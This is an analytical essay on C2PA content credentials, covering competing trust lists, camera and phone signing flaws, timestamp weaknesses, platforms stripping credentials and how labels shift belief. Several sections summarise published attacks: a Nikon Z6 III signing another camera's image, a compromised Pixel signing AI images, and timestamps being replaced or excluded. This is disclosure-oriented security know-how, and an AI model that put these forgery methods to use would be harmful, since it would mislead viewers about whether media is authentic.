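The agency's software signs a hash of the whole file apart from the space reserved for the signature, then writes the domain's name and the signature *s* into the file. A checking tool reads the name, looks up the key and computes the hash *h* again. The picture passes if

Verify(*pk*(*d*), *h*, *s*) = true.

Anyone with a domain can do this, and a domain often costs less than $20 a year. The agency doesn't need C2PA's approval, a security review or a registered business, and it can withdraw a key by changing its own entry in the directory.

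SEAL shows the viewer which domain signed a picture, but not how the picture was made. A signature from a famous newspaper's domain is informative, but one from a domain registered yesterday gives almost no information, and a forger can register a name that looks like the newspaper's. SEAL also leaves some gatekeepers in place, because companies called registries control the domains. A court can order a registry to suspend a domain. If a domain lapses, a stranger can buy it, publish a new key and sign pictures under the old owner's name. A newspaper whose domain was suspended could register one in another country the same day, but it would have to tell its readers the new name, and they could check its old pictures only if someone had saved the old key.

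Some designers would rather limit what a key holder knows. *Semantic Non-Assembly* (Ryan, 2026) describes a system called the Birthmark Standard in which one party checks the camera's credential and another records the image's hash, and neither has both. The first party cannot refuse a particular picture for what it shows, though it can still refuse every picture from a given camera. The separation holds if a thief or an official gets into one party's systems, but it can fail if two parties cooperate. A central server also sends control signals to the others, so somebody would have to govern it.

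### One file, two verdicts

IPTC has built a web page that shows what happens when trust lists differ. It checks signed sample pictures from publishers against both IPTC's list and the Content Authenticity Initiative's temporary one. According to IPTC, some files are valid against both lists and others against only one.

The agency might be on IPTC's list but sign the published photograph of the flooded street with a certificate from an authority that C2PA hasn't listed. A validator with both lists would then report a trusted publisher under IPTC's list, which includes the agency's own certificate, but only a valid credential under C2PA's list, which doesn't include the authority. The camera's original would get the opposite results.

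| File | Result with C2PA's list | Result with IPTC's list |
|---|---|---|
| The agency's published version | Valid | Trusted |
| The original from an approved camera | Trusted | Valid |
| A forgery signed under an invented authority | Valid | Valid |

Both verdicts on the published version are correct. C2PA hasn't approved the authority behind the signature, and IPTC has confirmed that the agency is a real news publisher. The problem arises when a website has room for only one icon and has to combine the two verdicts.

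Software that checks several trust lists could accept a picture if any list accepts the signer, or only if all of them do. Suppose there are three lists, each of which wrongly admits 2% of the forgers who apply and wrongly refuses 10% of honest applicants. If everyone applies to all three lists and the lists' mistakes are independent, the first rule admits about 6% of forgers and refuses 0.1% of honest applicants. The second admits only about 8 forgers in a million but refuses about 27% of honest applicants.

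| Rule | Forgers who get the trusted label | Honest signers who don't |
|---|---|---|
| One list alone | 2% | 10% |
| Any of the three is enough | 5.9% | 0.1% |
| All three must agree | 0.0008% | 27.1% |

The figures are invented, but the trade-off doesn't depend on them. Requiring approval from only one of the three lists nearly eliminates unfair refusals, but it gives a forger three chances to find a careless reviewer. Requiring approval from all three lets any list keeper block an applicant. In practice the lists would share some mistakes, for example if two of them relied on the same authority's identity check, so both rules would work less well than the table suggests.

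C2PA's rules favour the first arrangement, because a validator can add signers to the coalition's list but not remove signers from it. A competing list can therefore give the label to a signer C2PA has refused, but it cannot take the label from one C2PA has accepted unless the validator shows the competing list's verdict separately.

### Whoever sets the default

The main objection to competing lists is that most people will never choose one. They will see whatever result their browser, phone or social network displays, so the companies that make those products will decide whom to trust, instead of C2PA. Several of these companies already sit on C2PA's Steering Committee. If a platform checks only C2PA's list, a newsroom gains little there from being on IPTC's.

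C2PA has a large advantage over IPTC in getting its trust list adopted. In slides for an IPTC conference, Quinn (2025) relayed C2PA's plan to "strongly encourage" adoption of its official list. IPTC is still trying to persuade the makers of validators to use its own list, according to its *Certificate lists for the Verified News Publishers programme*. A validator can ignore IPTC's list without breaking C2PA's rules.

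The web has never had a single trust list, because Google, Apple, Microsoft and Mozilla each decide which authorities may vouch for websites. In June 2024 Google announced that Chrome would stop accepting new certificates from Entrust, a large authority, after repeated failures to follow the industry's rules. Mozilla soon followed, and by early 2025 Entrust had agreed to sell its website certificate business to a competitor, Sectigo. A shop can't tell its customers to switch browsers, so losing Chrome alone would have been close to fatal for an authority. Google seems to have had good reasons, and the threat of removal probably makes other authorities more careful, but removal would be just as effective if the reasons were bad.

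Supporters of several lists can reply that a default is still easier to change than a monopoly. If C2PA dropped the authority behind Agence France-Presse's certificate, a platform could load IPTC's list in its next update, since IPTC already publishes it in a form that C2PA validators can read. C2PA knows this, so it has a reason to be careful. The reply is persuasive for a famous news agency, whose removal would be widely reported, but much weaker for an app with a few hundred users, because no platform would change its settings for them.

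Another reply is that the default matters less to people who examine disputed pictures. A fact-checker, a court's expert or a picture editor can consult three lists, look up a SEAL signature and telephone the photographer, then publish the result. Newsrooms do work much like this, and it is probably the best argument for maintaining small lists even if the public never sees them. But it does little for a photographer whose picture spreads on social media without any journalist looking at it.

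Platforms could reduce the problem by naming the list behind each verdict. Readers learn more from "IPTC has confirmed that Agence France-Presse published this" than from "trusted", and a platform can show C2PA's verdict beside it when the two differ. The platform would still choose which lists to show and in what order.

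## Can any key holder keep false media out?

Telling readers which trust list a verdict relies on helps only if the verdict is right. A trust list stops the crudest forgery, an AI picture signed under an invented certificate authority. But the software engineer Goedecke says a clever attacker could "kind of" forge a C2PA signature, since they may be able to trick a real camera into signing. In 2025 and 2026, two people got Nikon and Google products to sign pictures that no certified camera had taken, without needing to steal a key. Public checking tools accepted the results.

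### A Nikon signs another camera's picture

Nikon added Content Credentials to its Z6 III camera in a firmware update on 27 August 2025. A week later, Nikon Rumors published photographer Adam Horshack's report of a way around the protection in *Major vulnerability in Nikon's C2PA feature on the Z6 III* (2025). The camera can blend two exposures into one picture, and the first can be an existing file on the memory card. Horshack chose a file from another Z6 III, which had no signing certificate, then took the second exposure with the lens cap on. The certified camera signed the result, although everything visible in it came from the uncertified one. The picture passed the Content Authenticity Initiative's online check, according to PetaPixel's *Nikon Z6 III's C2PA Functionality Has a Significant Security Vulnerability*.

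Over the following weeks Horshack got the camera to sign an AI-generated image of a pug flying a plane. This took more work because he first had to convert the image into Nikon's raw format. The signed picture was a direct digital copy of the AI image, so software that looks for signs of a photographed screen would have found none.

The cryptography worked, but the camera's software accepted a file it should have refused, and the camera then correctly signed the result. PetaPixel suggested that the blending mode could reject unsigned files, or that the camera could stop signing blended pictures. Both fixes seem modest. A tester who tried every shooting mode might well have found the fault before the launch, but an inspector who looked only at how Nikon stores its keys would have missed it.

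Nikon confirmed the fault on 4 September and suspended the service. In an email later that month, it told users that it would invalidate every certificate issued since the launch, and that pictures signed with them could no longer serve as proof of provenance. Digital Camera World's *Nikon revokes all C2PA image authenticity certificates after major vulnerability exposed* also reported that the revocation covered all certificates to date. Golaszewski and colleagues date the revocation to November 2025, but in a summary dated 23 April 2026 they write that more than six months had passed since then. September fits that interval better, and in Horshack's own tests his pictures were already failing revocation checks that month. Nikon promised to announce the service's return on its website but gave no timetable.

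Nikon could not undo the damage by itself. PetaPixel's *Nikon Can’t Fully Solve the Z6 III’s C2PA Problems Alone* explains that the suspension only stopped cameras from getting new certificates. Nikon's cloud service deleted a camera's existing certificate only when the owner connected the camera, so a forger could keep signing by not connecting.

Revocation is meant for this situation, but the available checking tools did not look for revoked certificates unless the user told them to. When Horshack forced the check, his pictures correctly failed. Nikon does not control those tools, as heise's *Nikon struggles with security problems in photo authentication* also notes. Horshack asked the developers of one open-source tool to turn the check on by default.

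The problem persisted in 2026, when Golaszewski and colleagues put one of the false Nikon pictures through two validators that conform to C2PA's standard. Adobe's tool reported the signature as valid and Verifieddit reported it as invalid, but neither mentioned that the certificate had been revoked. The revocation probably had more effect on honest photographers, whom Nikon had told by email not to rely on their pictures, than on anyone willing to ignore it.

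Trusted timestamps complicate the clean-up further. C2PA's exception for pictures timestamped before the revocation date protects a genuine picture from the camera's first week on the service, but it would also protect a forgery from that week. The issuer can backdate the revocation to the launch, but that removes the protection from both.

### The key stays in the chip and signs the fake anyway

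Google's product was better protected than Nikon's. Its Pixel Camera app holds the higher of C2PA's two assurance levels, and Lynch and Hanna (2025), writing for Google, pointed out that only Android could offer that level for a mobile app. David Buchanan, a security researcher, chose Android for that reason. His *C2PA Cameras Do Not Survive Contact With Reality*, published on 25 August 2026, showed that somebody who controls such a phone's operating system can make it sign any file as a photograph.

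The weakness is in how Google decides whether to give a phone a certificate. The phone's security hardware sends a signed report on its software, including whether the startup lock is in place and which security update the phone has. If the owner openly replaces the operating system, the change appears in the report and Google refuses the certificate. But an attacker who takes over the running system through a security flaw changes nothing the report covers, so the phone still looks genuine.

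The signing key is in a separate chip and never leaves it. That defence held in Buchanan's tests, but it did not keep false media out. The chip signs data that the operating system passes to it and cannot check whether the data came from the camera, so an attacker who can send it instructions doesn't need to copy the key. Buchanan produced an AI-generated image that a public validator presented as an unedited Pixel photograph, and a video that YouTube labelled as "captured with a camera".

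Google appears to have removed the YouTube label within hours, presumably by hand, and Buchanan replaced the video with another forgery. He had reported the weaknesses to the affected companies at least 90 days before publishing. Removing the label from one known video does not stop forgeries that nobody has announced.

Google can patch software flaws, although when Buchanan published, a public attack worked even on fully updated Pixels. He says people are finding such flaws faster than Google can ship patches, partly because of AI models. Cheap physical attacks on the hardware are harder to deal with, because the phones are already in use. A security update stopped his method on one inexpensive Samsung model, but he doubts that most existing phones will get an adequate defence.

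A reasonable reply is that very few people who spread fakes will break into a phone first. If the credential stops nearly all casual forgers, it is useful even though experts can defeat it. The difficulty is that its usefulness depends on who might have made the picture. The evidence that a trusted label provides can be written as a ratio:

*R* = P(label | genuine picture) / P(label | forgery).

Suppose 90% of genuine pictures from a certain phone keep their label, while one casual forger in a thousand gets one. Then *R* = 0.9 / 0.001 = 900, and the label is very strong evidence against a casual forgery. If an intelligence agency can get the label on 90% of its forgeries, *R* = 1, and the label is no evidence against a forgery by that agency. The figures are invented, but Buchanan notes that governments and phone-forensics companies already stockpile private methods of breaking into phones.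 These governments and companies are also among the parties that a journalist investigating a dam failure would most want to rule out.

Google's privacy protection also makes it harder to find a forger's other fakes. Google (2025) promises that not even the company can link a phone's pictures. If so, an investigator who proves that one picture is false can ask Google to revoke its certificate, but Google cannot use that certificate to find the others. Buchanan's attack should not work directly against Apple's system, which signs at the sensor. Before the launch, he guessed that Apple's control over its hardware would lead forgers to photograph screens instead.

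### Faults that every product inherits

Nikon and Google can each fix their own products, but neither can change the specification alone. In April 2026, eleven researchers, most of them at the University of Maryland, Baltimore County, published what they call the first comprehensive independent security analysis of C2PA. One of them, Edward Zieglar, works at the US National Security Agency, which had recommended Content Credentials the year before, but the study doesn't represent the agency's view just because he took part. Another, Neal Krawetz, has a stake in the outcome because his SEAL system is an alternative to C2PA.

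Golaszewski and colleagues analysed version 2.2 of the specification and an early version of the conformance program. They built formal models of the exchange between the program that signs a file, the time-stamping authority and the validator to establish which guarantees hold for each party when an attacker interferes. They also ran sample files through several public validators and took pictures with a Pixel 10.

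C2PA makes two security claims: a validator will detect any change to the credential and any change to the parts of the file that the hash covers. The researchers added three goals they consider essential. The signer and the validator should agree on the timestamp, validators with the same rules and trust lists should reach the same result, and a change to any part of the file should be detectable. They concluded that C2PA meets none of the five.

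"Fails every goal" is accurate in a strict sense, but it doesn't mean that anyone can alter a signed photograph unnoticed. When Golaszewski and colleagues announced a talk on the same work in February, they wrote that C2PA does achieve its limited goal of making changes to the assertions evident. The two statements differ over stolen keys. The signature exposes tampering as long as the key is safe, but a validator that never checks for revocation will also accept a thief's signature, which leaves no guarantee.

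The study supports Horshack's finding on revocation. C2PA makes the online query optional to protect viewers' privacy, but it also forbids the alternative of a downloadable revocation list like the kind Apple uses. Golaszewski and colleagues argue that such lists protect privacy better than the query does. If they are right, C2PA sacrificed security for privacy when a downloadable list would have protected privacy better.

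#### Timestamps that anyone can replace

The weakness in timestamps follows from the order of the steps. The camera first signs its claim, producing the signature *s*. The time-stamping authority then signs a hash of *s* together with the current time *t*:

*T* = Sign(*tk*, [*H*(*s*), *t*]),

where *tk* is the authority's key. The timestamp *T* refers to the signature, but the signature cannot refer to *T*, because *T* didn't exist when the camera signed. Someone else can therefore delete *T*, request a new stamp for the same signature, and put that in the file. Both stamps are genuine, and nothing in the signed record shows which came first.

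If the authority is honest, a replacement stamp is always later than the original. Someone could give a genuine photograph of last year's flood a stamp from this morning, provided the camera's certificate has not expired. The credential may also contain the camera's own date, which would contradict the new stamp, but validators in the study displayed the altered time without warning that it might not be the original. The researchers propose including a signed, timestamped statement among the assertions. A camera could get a stamp for the image's hash before signing and list it in the claim, so nobody could replace that stamp without breaking the signature.

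A dishonest signer can also make a picture look older than it is by abusing the rule that lets the Pixel leave its location field out of the hash. In *How to Hack Time, With C2PA* (2026), Buchanan left the picture itself out of the hash. This let him get a genuine timestamp from a time-stamping authority and then alter the picture without invalidating the timestamp. His photograph of a lottery ticket appeared to show the winning numbers hours before the draw.

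C2PA could not ban all exclusions, because some file formats need them. A PNG file, for instance, contains checksums that change when a program inserts the signature. Buchanan recommends that C2PA specify which bytes a product may leave out in each format and require validators to reject any other exclusion. C2PA would have to do this because it writes the standard, and no camera maker can set the rules for the others.

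#### Validators that disagree

The study also found that validators disagreed for reasons other than differences in their trust lists. The same image was valid in one widely used tool and invalid in another, and users could get conflicting answers about whether AI had made it. Golaszewski and colleagues blame missing version information, uncertainty over which of several credentials in a file is current, and rules that let validators ignore badly formed fields. For a picture editor, this may be worse than a plain failure, because anyone in a dispute can pick the tool that gives the answer they want.

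The conformance program has done little to keep false media out. The Content Authenticity Initiative presents it as a check that products create, sign and read credentials correctly, but according to the study, the program sets no security requirements for validators and approves products largely on companies' own reports, without inspecting their source code. Even honest compliance has limits, since the researchers found that the Pixel 10 followed the specification but at first left important metadata out of the signed claim.

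#### Signatures that run out

Genuine pictures can also fail validation. The Arizona Secretary of State's office signed an image in a C2PA pilot program, and it passed validation in January 2025. A year later, the unchanged file failed in two public tools. Golaszewski and colleagues attribute such failures partly to expired certificates and report that some media became unverifiable within months.

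US law requires officials to keep some election records for 22 months. If a county signed a photograph on the first day of a one-year certificate and added no timestamp, validators would stop accepting it ten months before the county could discard it. The researchers cite similar retention periods for certain financial records (25 months) and political advertisements (two years).

Google points to trusted timestamps as the remedy, but they are optional, and because the signed record doesn't mention them, anyone can remove one undetected. Once the certificate has expired, adding a new timestamp doesn't help. Someone could therefore discredit an old photograph just by circulating a copy without its timestamp.

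C2PA's most concrete response to the study was to change its specification. Version 2.3, from January 2026, includes some of the researchers' suggestions, as does the Pixel 10. Version 2.4, from April, addresses none of their remaining concerns, according to the study. The researchers still call C2PA a promising idea but advise against relying on it yet for journalism, legal evidence or financial disclosures.

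### Making a real picture look false

Most of these attacks make a false picture look true. In their study for Microsoft, Young and colleagues also examined what they call reversal attacks, which can make authentic content appear synthetic or synthetic content appear authentic. Microsoft helped found C2PA, so it had little reason to exaggerate the standard's weaknesses.

Suppose the owner of the failed dam wants people to doubt the photograph of the flooded street. An employee uses an AI editing program to make a change to the sky that nobody will notice, then posts the result. The program truthfully records that it used AI and signs the record with its own key. A platform with room for one short label may then describe the picture as edited with AI. Every signature is genuine and every key holder has followed the rules, so there are no grounds for revoking a key.

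The remedy in this case is to display the edits better. Young and colleagues recommend that checking sites show where a picture was edited and, when possible, include thumbnails of the images used to make it. A reader could then see that the car, the water and the broken dam are the same as in the original. They also want platforms to let users download the complete record. Platforms can do all this without anyone's permission, but a trust list cannot show readers what was edited.

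Watermarks can reconnect a picture to its lost credential, as *Trustworthy synthetic visual media* (2026) also notes, but an attacker who can query a public watermark detector as often as they like may learn how to defeat it. Young and colleagues therefore recommend further safeguards, such as multiple watermarks, before companies open their detectors to the public.

Real pictures can get the wrong label without any attacker. In October 2026, the British fact-checking organisation Full Fact (2026) found that Google's detector had labelled five images shared by politicians as "made or edited" with AI, although the people who posted them said the images weren't. Google updated the detector after the investigation. The detector reads Google's SynthID watermark and isn't part of C2PA, but its wrong results would have given people the same reason to doubt a real photograph as a wrong C2PA label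 would.

### What a stricter central body could repair

A stricter C2PA could fix many of these faults, since several come from its own rules, but others come from devices it doesn't build.

| Fault | Where it comes from | What C2PA could do | What would remain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tools accept revoked certificates | Optional checks | Require checks and allow downloadable lists | Forgeries that nobody has discovered |
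| Timestamps can be replaced | Order of signing | Put a timestamp inside the signed claim | Cameras that cannot connect |
| Parts of a file go unprotected | Broad exclusions | Set limits for each file format | Old validators |
| Validators contradict each other | Loose rules, no testing | Test every validator on the same files | Different trust lists |
| Credentials expire | Missing timestamps | Require timestamps | Stamps that somebody removes |
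| A camera signs a foreign image | Camera software | Order tests before approval | Modes that testers overlook |
| An attacker controls the phone | Operating system or hardware | Lower its rating or refuse certificates | Phones already in use |
| A camera photographs a screen | The scene in front of the lens | Very little | Nearly all of it |

The first five faults support the coalition's case for central rules, though they reflect badly on how it has used its power so far. When many validators rely on the same open-source code, changing one default setting could spread the revocation check to most of them within months. If fifty companies each ran a private system, each would have to make the repair separately. A public supervisor could also order the change, but somebody would still have to write it into the specification.

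Device faults are different because neither C2PA nor a government can repair a phone. They can still demand outside testing, require manufacturers to report flaws quickly, and stop certifying a model that proves unsafe. Young and colleagues want signing certificates to reflect a device's actual security, and want the lists used by checking sites to be updated after each incident. But if a flaw has no patch, refusing certificates to every affected phone would protect viewers from a few forgers while taking credentials away from millions of honest owners.

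Short-lived certificates would limit some of the damage. A stolen or misused camera with a one-year certificate might go on signing for months if its owner keeps it offline, but one with a seven-day certificate would have to stop within a week. The same rule would stop an honest photographer from signing after a week without a connection in a flooded valley. It would also make every picture depend more on its timestamp, so it isn't worth adopting until C2PA makes timestamps harder to remove.

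### One label, many products

Putting more products under the same trusted label gives forgers more places to look for a weakness. If each of *n* products has an independent chance *p* of containing a flaw that a forger can use, the chance that at least one of them does is

1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ.

If each of fifty products has a 5% chance of containing a flaw that a forger can use, the forger has about a 92% chance of finding at least one usable product. Even if outside audits cut the chance for each product to 1%, which would be an excellent result, the forger would still have a 39% chance. These figures assume that flaws are independent, but real phones share chips and operating systems, so a single discovery may open many products at once.

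This matters most if viewers see only the word "trusted". If the label names the product, a picture editor can discount one model after a bad report and still accept the rest. Apple's separate system has an advantage because a flaw in a Nikon camera cannot produce a false reference image, though all reference images still depend on one signing key.

Shared certificate authorities concentrate risk in a similar way. A thief who steals the key of an authority that serves ten manufacturers can issue certificates in all ten names. C2PA can drop the authority from its list, but then new pictures from all ten manufacturers won't be marked as trusted until the manufacturers find another authority, and older pictures may lose their trusted status too. An authority can limit the harm by keeping its main key offline and certifying each manufacturer through a separate intermediate key, which it can revoke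 without affecting the others.

Very fine divisions, such as Google's separate certificate for each picture, can make revocation lists very long. If a hardware flaw affected a million phones that had each signed a thousand pictures, a list of all the suspect certificates would contain a billion entries and, at 16 bytes each, take up 16 gigabytes before compression. Google could instead revoke the intermediate certificate above them with a single entry, but this would also invalidate the credentials of the genuine pictures it covers.

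## Will media without credentials be distrusted or hidden?

If Google revoked the certificates of a whole phone model, its owners would have genuine pictures but no trusted credential, like most photographers today. When C2PA published its first specification in January 2022, WITNESS asked what would happen to community media that couldn't afford the tools, or preferred not to use them, if audiences came to expect a credential.

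By March 2025, WITNESS thought a divide was unavoidable. Its essay *Tomorrows great digital divide* (2025) argues that much online media will never have traceable provenance, because people can use open-source AI tools that add no marks and because old footage predates the technology. It warns that audiences may trust one journalist's picture over another's only because the first journalist had the right camera, and that courts may dismiss evidence of abuses because it lacks cryptographic metadata. Both warnings are forecasts, and the essay cites no case of either.

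Supporters reply that viewers can infer nothing from a missing credential. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* takes this position, and YouTube tells viewers that a video without its camera notice has not necessarily been altered. Publicity for credentials is less careful. In October 2026 the British government presented its trial of C2PA credentials as a way of "helping you spot trusted government content", which invites people to wonder whether content without credentials can be trusted.

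### What a missing credential tells a viewer

The supporters' reply can be checked with some arithmetic. Let *g* be the share of pictures that are genuine and *c* the share of genuine pictures that reach the viewer with a credential. Assume for simplicity that no fake has one. Then

P(genuine | no credential) = *g*(1 − *c*) / [*g*(1 − *c*) + (1 − *g*)].

Suppose 90% of the pictures of the flooded street are genuine. If 5% of the genuine ones have credentials, a picture without credentials still has an 89.5% chance of being genuine, so their absence hardly matters. If half have credentials, the chance falls to 82%, and if nine in ten have them, it falls to 47%. The supporters are nearly right while credentials are rare, but they would be wrong if their standard were widely adopted. Even viewers who understood the technology would then have reason to doubt pictures without credentials.

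The calculation can be unfair because it treats all photographers alike. If the viewer knows that a picture came from an old phone that cannot sign, *c* is zero for that phone and the chance stays at 90%. A missing credential counts against a picture only if its photographer could have had one. A picture editor can call a witness and ask about the phone, but someone scrolling through a feed can't.

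### Who could sign a photograph in December 2026

Sony began supplying its signing system to news organisations in 2023 and opened it to individuals on 2 December 2026. "Most photographers do not have an institution behind them," the Sony executive Yang Cheng said at the launch, as quoted in Pageau's *Sony Electronics Expands Its Camera Authenticity Solution to Photographers* (2026). Individuals need a $24.99-a-year licence and one of ten camera models. The cheapest of these, the FX30, cost about $1,800 at its 2022 launch. Only news organisations can use Sony's video verification, according to Stout's *Sony Camera Verify now widely available*.

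The licence lets the camera sign pictures. The photographer can then upload a signed picture to Camera Verify, a service Sony has now opened, which produces a web page confirming that the camera captured it, summarising the edits and identifying the issuer. The service can also use depth information recorded at the moment of exposure to show that the subject was three-dimensional. This can help detect forgeries made by photographing a screen, although Stout notes that the system can't always tell. Sony's *Camera Authenticity Solution* (2026) lists one free report a month or 30 for $7.99, and Stout reports that 100 cost $19.99. Like C2PA, Sony does not vouch for claims about what a picture shows.

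Other makers' terms vary widely. The table combines Stout's survey of the camera makers with what Google and Apple offer on phones.

| Maker | Who could sign new photographs | Main condition |
|---|---|---|
| Sony | News organisations and individuals | One of ten models and a yearly licence |
| Leica | Buyers of several models | The camera itself; the M11-P cost about $9,200 at launch |
| Canon | News organisations, since May 2026 | Canon's system for newsrooms |
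| Nikon | Nobody, since the 2025 suspension | Nikon has not restored the service |
| Fujifilm, Panasonic | Nobody yet | Both support the standard but have released no product |
| Google | Owners of a Pixel 10 | The built-in camera app, which signs automatically |
| Apple | Owners of an iPhone 18 Pro or Pro Max | Reference mode, switched on beforehand |

Most iPhone owners cannot use Apple's system because it depends on a new sensor in the main camera (Apple, 2026), so a software update cannot bring it to older models. Apple also held back the cheaper iPhone 18 until spring (IDC, 2026), so the cheapest new phone with the feature costs $1,199.

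#### What one picture costs

Suppose the agency's photographer reaches the flooded street with a suitable Sony camera that the agency would have bought anyway. At the price for individuals, the signing licence adds $24.99 a year, which is less than a tenth of a cent per signature for someone who takes 40,000 pictures a year. The 30-report plan adds $95.88, for a total of about $121 a year, which the agency can charge to the business.

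Suppose a bystander with a working five-year-old phone takes only one picture that anybody will ever want to verify. To give that picture a credential from the phone's maker, the bystander would have needed, before the dam broke, an iPhone 18 Pro at $1,199 or a Pixel 10, which launched at $799. The iPhone costs about ten times the photographer's yearly bill. A bystander who already owned a Pixel 10 would have paid nothing extra, whereas Sony's customers need the licence as well as the camera.

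Price is therefore likely to be a smaller obstacle in ten years than it is now, at least where people replace their phones often. California's law will speed this up by requiring makers to build provenance data into new devices from 2028. Price will probably remain an obstacle longest where people buy phones second-hand, including many of the places where WITNESS works.

Free apps exist for people with older phones, but they have to be open at the right moment. The Carter Center, which observes elections, tried two such apps during its 2024 mission in Venezuela after ruling out dedicated cameras because of their cost. It installed the apps on observers' work phones and trained the observers to use them. Ingo Boltz, who worked on the project, reports in the Electoral Integrity Project's *Content Credentialed Media in Election Observation Missions* that observers still often used the phone's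 ordinary camera, especially when time was short, and that some apps took so long to start that the moment could pass. Few bystanders are likely to do better than these trained observers.

The bystander could send the picture to the agency to sign. That would tie the picture to a known name, but it could not show that the picture was unaltered when the agency received it. The Carter Center considered signing its own pictures after capture and decided against it because a signature would not persuade people who distrusted the Center, and people who trusted it didn't need one. The agency's name would still help a bystander whom nobody knows, but only if the agency decides to publish the picture.

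### What happens to a credential after upload

Media with credentials usually loses them when posted. In 2024, Boltz found that Facebook, Instagram, X and YouTube stripped credentials on upload, while LinkedIn and TikTok kept them and displayed some of their contents. Sending a picture through WhatsApp, Telegram or Signal also removed its credentials, as did saving it to an iPhone's ordinary photo album. Email attachments and most cloud storage left them intact.

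Journalists have since tested the platforms more systematically, though with AI-generated files. The Washington Post's *We uploaded a fake video to 8 social apps* (2025) followed one video made with OpenAI's Sora. Indicator, a publication that investigates digital deception, ran a larger audit of Instagram, LinkedIn, Pinterest, TikTok and YouTube in October 2025. It tested the same five platforms again for *AI labeling is still very much a work in progress* (March 2026).

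| Test | Material | Result |
|---|---|---|
| The Washington Post, October 2025 | One video on eight platforms | None kept the credential; only YouTube disclosed anything |
| Indicator, October 2025 | 516 posts on five platforms | 169 correctly labelled, or 33% |
| Indicator, March 2026 | More than 200 images and videos on five platforms | LinkedIn and Pinterest labelled 67%, YouTube about half, TikTok about a third; Instagram labelled 15 of 105 images |

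The Post tested only one video, which is too few to rank the platforms, but it did check whether the record survived, which a count of labels doesn't show. Indicator's audits are better evidence of how often people see a label. All the platforms except Instagram improved between the two rounds.

Some of the failures came from incompatible formats. IPTC's *AI disclosure on social media a work in progress* reports that LinkedIn recognised everything from Google and OpenAI in March but nothing from Meta, which used IPTC's simpler tag instead of C2PA. Pinterest read that tag and OpenAI's credentials but missed Google's, which follow a different version of the C2PA standard. Instagram appeared to read only the simpler tag, although its owner, Meta, sits on C2PA's Steering Committee. Instagram would presumably have missed the credentials on a Sony or Pixel photograph too.

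None of these tests used a photograph signed by a camera, so they are only indirect evidence of what would happen to the agency's picture. Platforms also differ in what they display when they detect a credential. In a February 2026 comparison by Young and colleagues, LinkedIn automatically put an icon on an AI image that had Content Credentials. The Facebook, Instagram and TikTok examples relied on the person posting the image to switch on an AI label.

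YouTube is the clearest case of a platform that rewards camera credentials. To get its "captured with a camera" notice, a video must be recorded with a tool that supports C2PA version 2.1 or later and have no edits to its sound or visuals. Viewers have to expand the description to see the notice. The no-edits rule is stricter than C2PA's design. In 2022, WITNESS hoped that an activist could blur the faces in a video and let the credential record exactly what had changed. On YouTube, blurring the faces would make the video ineligible for the notice.

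YouTube can also show the notice without passing the credential on. In the Post's test, it added its own disclosure to the Sora video but stripped the credential. YouTube often names the signing authority in an "Info from" line, but a viewer who can't get the credential has to trust YouTube for the rest. Sony's web reports avoid this problem by keeping the result on Sony's site. Photographers can post the link beside the picture, but it is easily lost when somebody else copies the picture.

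Although this stripping hurts photographers with credentials, it protects those without them. The *c* in the formula counts only credentials that reach the viewer, so if platforms discard nearly all credentials, a missing one is almost no evidence of anything. That will start to change in January 2027 if California's ban on knowingly stripping provenance data works as intended.

### Do platforms hide unsigned pictures?

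There is little sign that platforms demote media for lacking credentials, though several have begun to demote AI-generated content. According to Compare the Cloud's *Seven Major Platforms Have Independently Moved to Demote AI-Generated Content*, LinkedIn uses classifiers to reduce recommendations of low-quality AI posts, and Snapchat stopped recommending wholly AI-generated videos in its Spotlight feed in August 2026. Neither policy targets real photographs that lack credentials.

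Outsiders would struggle to detect a platform quietly favoring media with credentials. Andy Parsons, who leads Adobe's work on content authenticity, told Indicator in 2025 that many platforms read C2PA data but sometimes use it only internally. One known use is enforcing advertising rules. This doesn't show that any platform ranks photographs by their credentials, but a platform could do so without changing anything its users can see.

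Unsigned pictures could also end up hidden without any rule against them. Suppose a platform's classifier wrongly flags 1% of real photographs as AI-generated, or 10,000 out of a million. If half of those had camera credentials and the platform accepted them as proof, it would clear those 5,000 and demote the 5,000 unsigned ones. The platform could still truthfully say that it never penalised anyone for lacking a credential. Human review of appeals would help, as long as the reviewers accepted other evidence, such as the original file or more pictures from the same scene.

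The incentive to rely on credentials may grow. At the end of 2025 Adam Mosseri, the head of Instagram, predicted that platforms would get worse at spotting AI content as it improved, and that it would be "more practical to fingerprint real media than fake media", according to Engadget's *Instagram chief*. He suggested that camera makers could sign pictures at capture. Instagram labelled only 14% of AI images a few months later, so his forecast is weak evidence of what it will do. But a feed built on his idea is what WITNESS fears, because it would have to group the bystander's picture with the fakes.

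### How labels change belief in everything else

Before camera credentials reached consumers, psychologists had studied a similar problem with warnings on news headlines. *The Implied Truth Effect* (Pennycook, Bear and colleagues, 2020) tested the effect of putting warnings on only some false headlines. In its first experiment, with 5,271 online participants, the warnings made people believe the marked headlines less and the unmarked false ones more. People apparently took the absence of a warning as a sign that somebody had checked the headline.

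In the second experiment, 1,568 participants said which headlines they would consider sharing. This experiment is more useful here because some participants also saw true headlines marked as true.

| What participants saw | Unmarked false headlines they would consider sharing |
|---|---|
| No marks at all | 29.8% |
| Warnings on some false headlines | 36.2% |
| Warnings, and marks on some true headlines | 26.9% |

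An AI label works like the warning, and a camera credential is more like the mark on a true headline. If people treat photographs as they treated headlines, AI labels make unmarked pictures more believable and camera credentials make them less believable.

Höltervennhoff, Ricker and colleagues (2025) have since tested the first half of that prediction directly with pictures in *Security Benefits and Side Effects of Labeling AI-Generated Images*, a survey of more than 1,300 people in the United States and the European Union. Labelling AI images made participants more likely to believe false claims accompanied by human-made images. It also made them less likely to believe accurate claims illustrated with labelled images, which disadvantages honest users of AI. Because most labels on social media today concern AI, these effects currently favour unsigned pictures, including misleading ones.

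The critics' case against credentials depends on the second half, for which the evidence is weaker. The drop from 29.8% to 26.9% is small, and it concerns false headlines, whereas the bystander's picture is real. Participants were also choosing what to share, not rating what they believed, and the marks judged whether a story was true, which a camera credential doesn't do. A better test would show people a feed of real photographs, vary the share with camera labels, and measure belief in the unlabeled ones. The formula suggests that the effect should be slight when 5% of photographs are labeled and large when 90% are, so an experiment at today's level of adoption could miss it.

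Other experiments measure only the effect on the labelled item. In the BBC's trial, people reported more trust in content after seeing its provenance. *Labeling Synthetic Content* (2025), by Dilrukshi Gamage, Arosha Bandara and others, reports an experiment that randomly assigned 911 people to ten label designs or a control group. The labels made people more likely to believe that content was AI-generated but did not significantly change whether they would like, comment on or share it. Bandara, of the Open University, warned in an interview with the Post that people might come to mistrust all media "until it can be positively authenticated", which goes well beyond that result.

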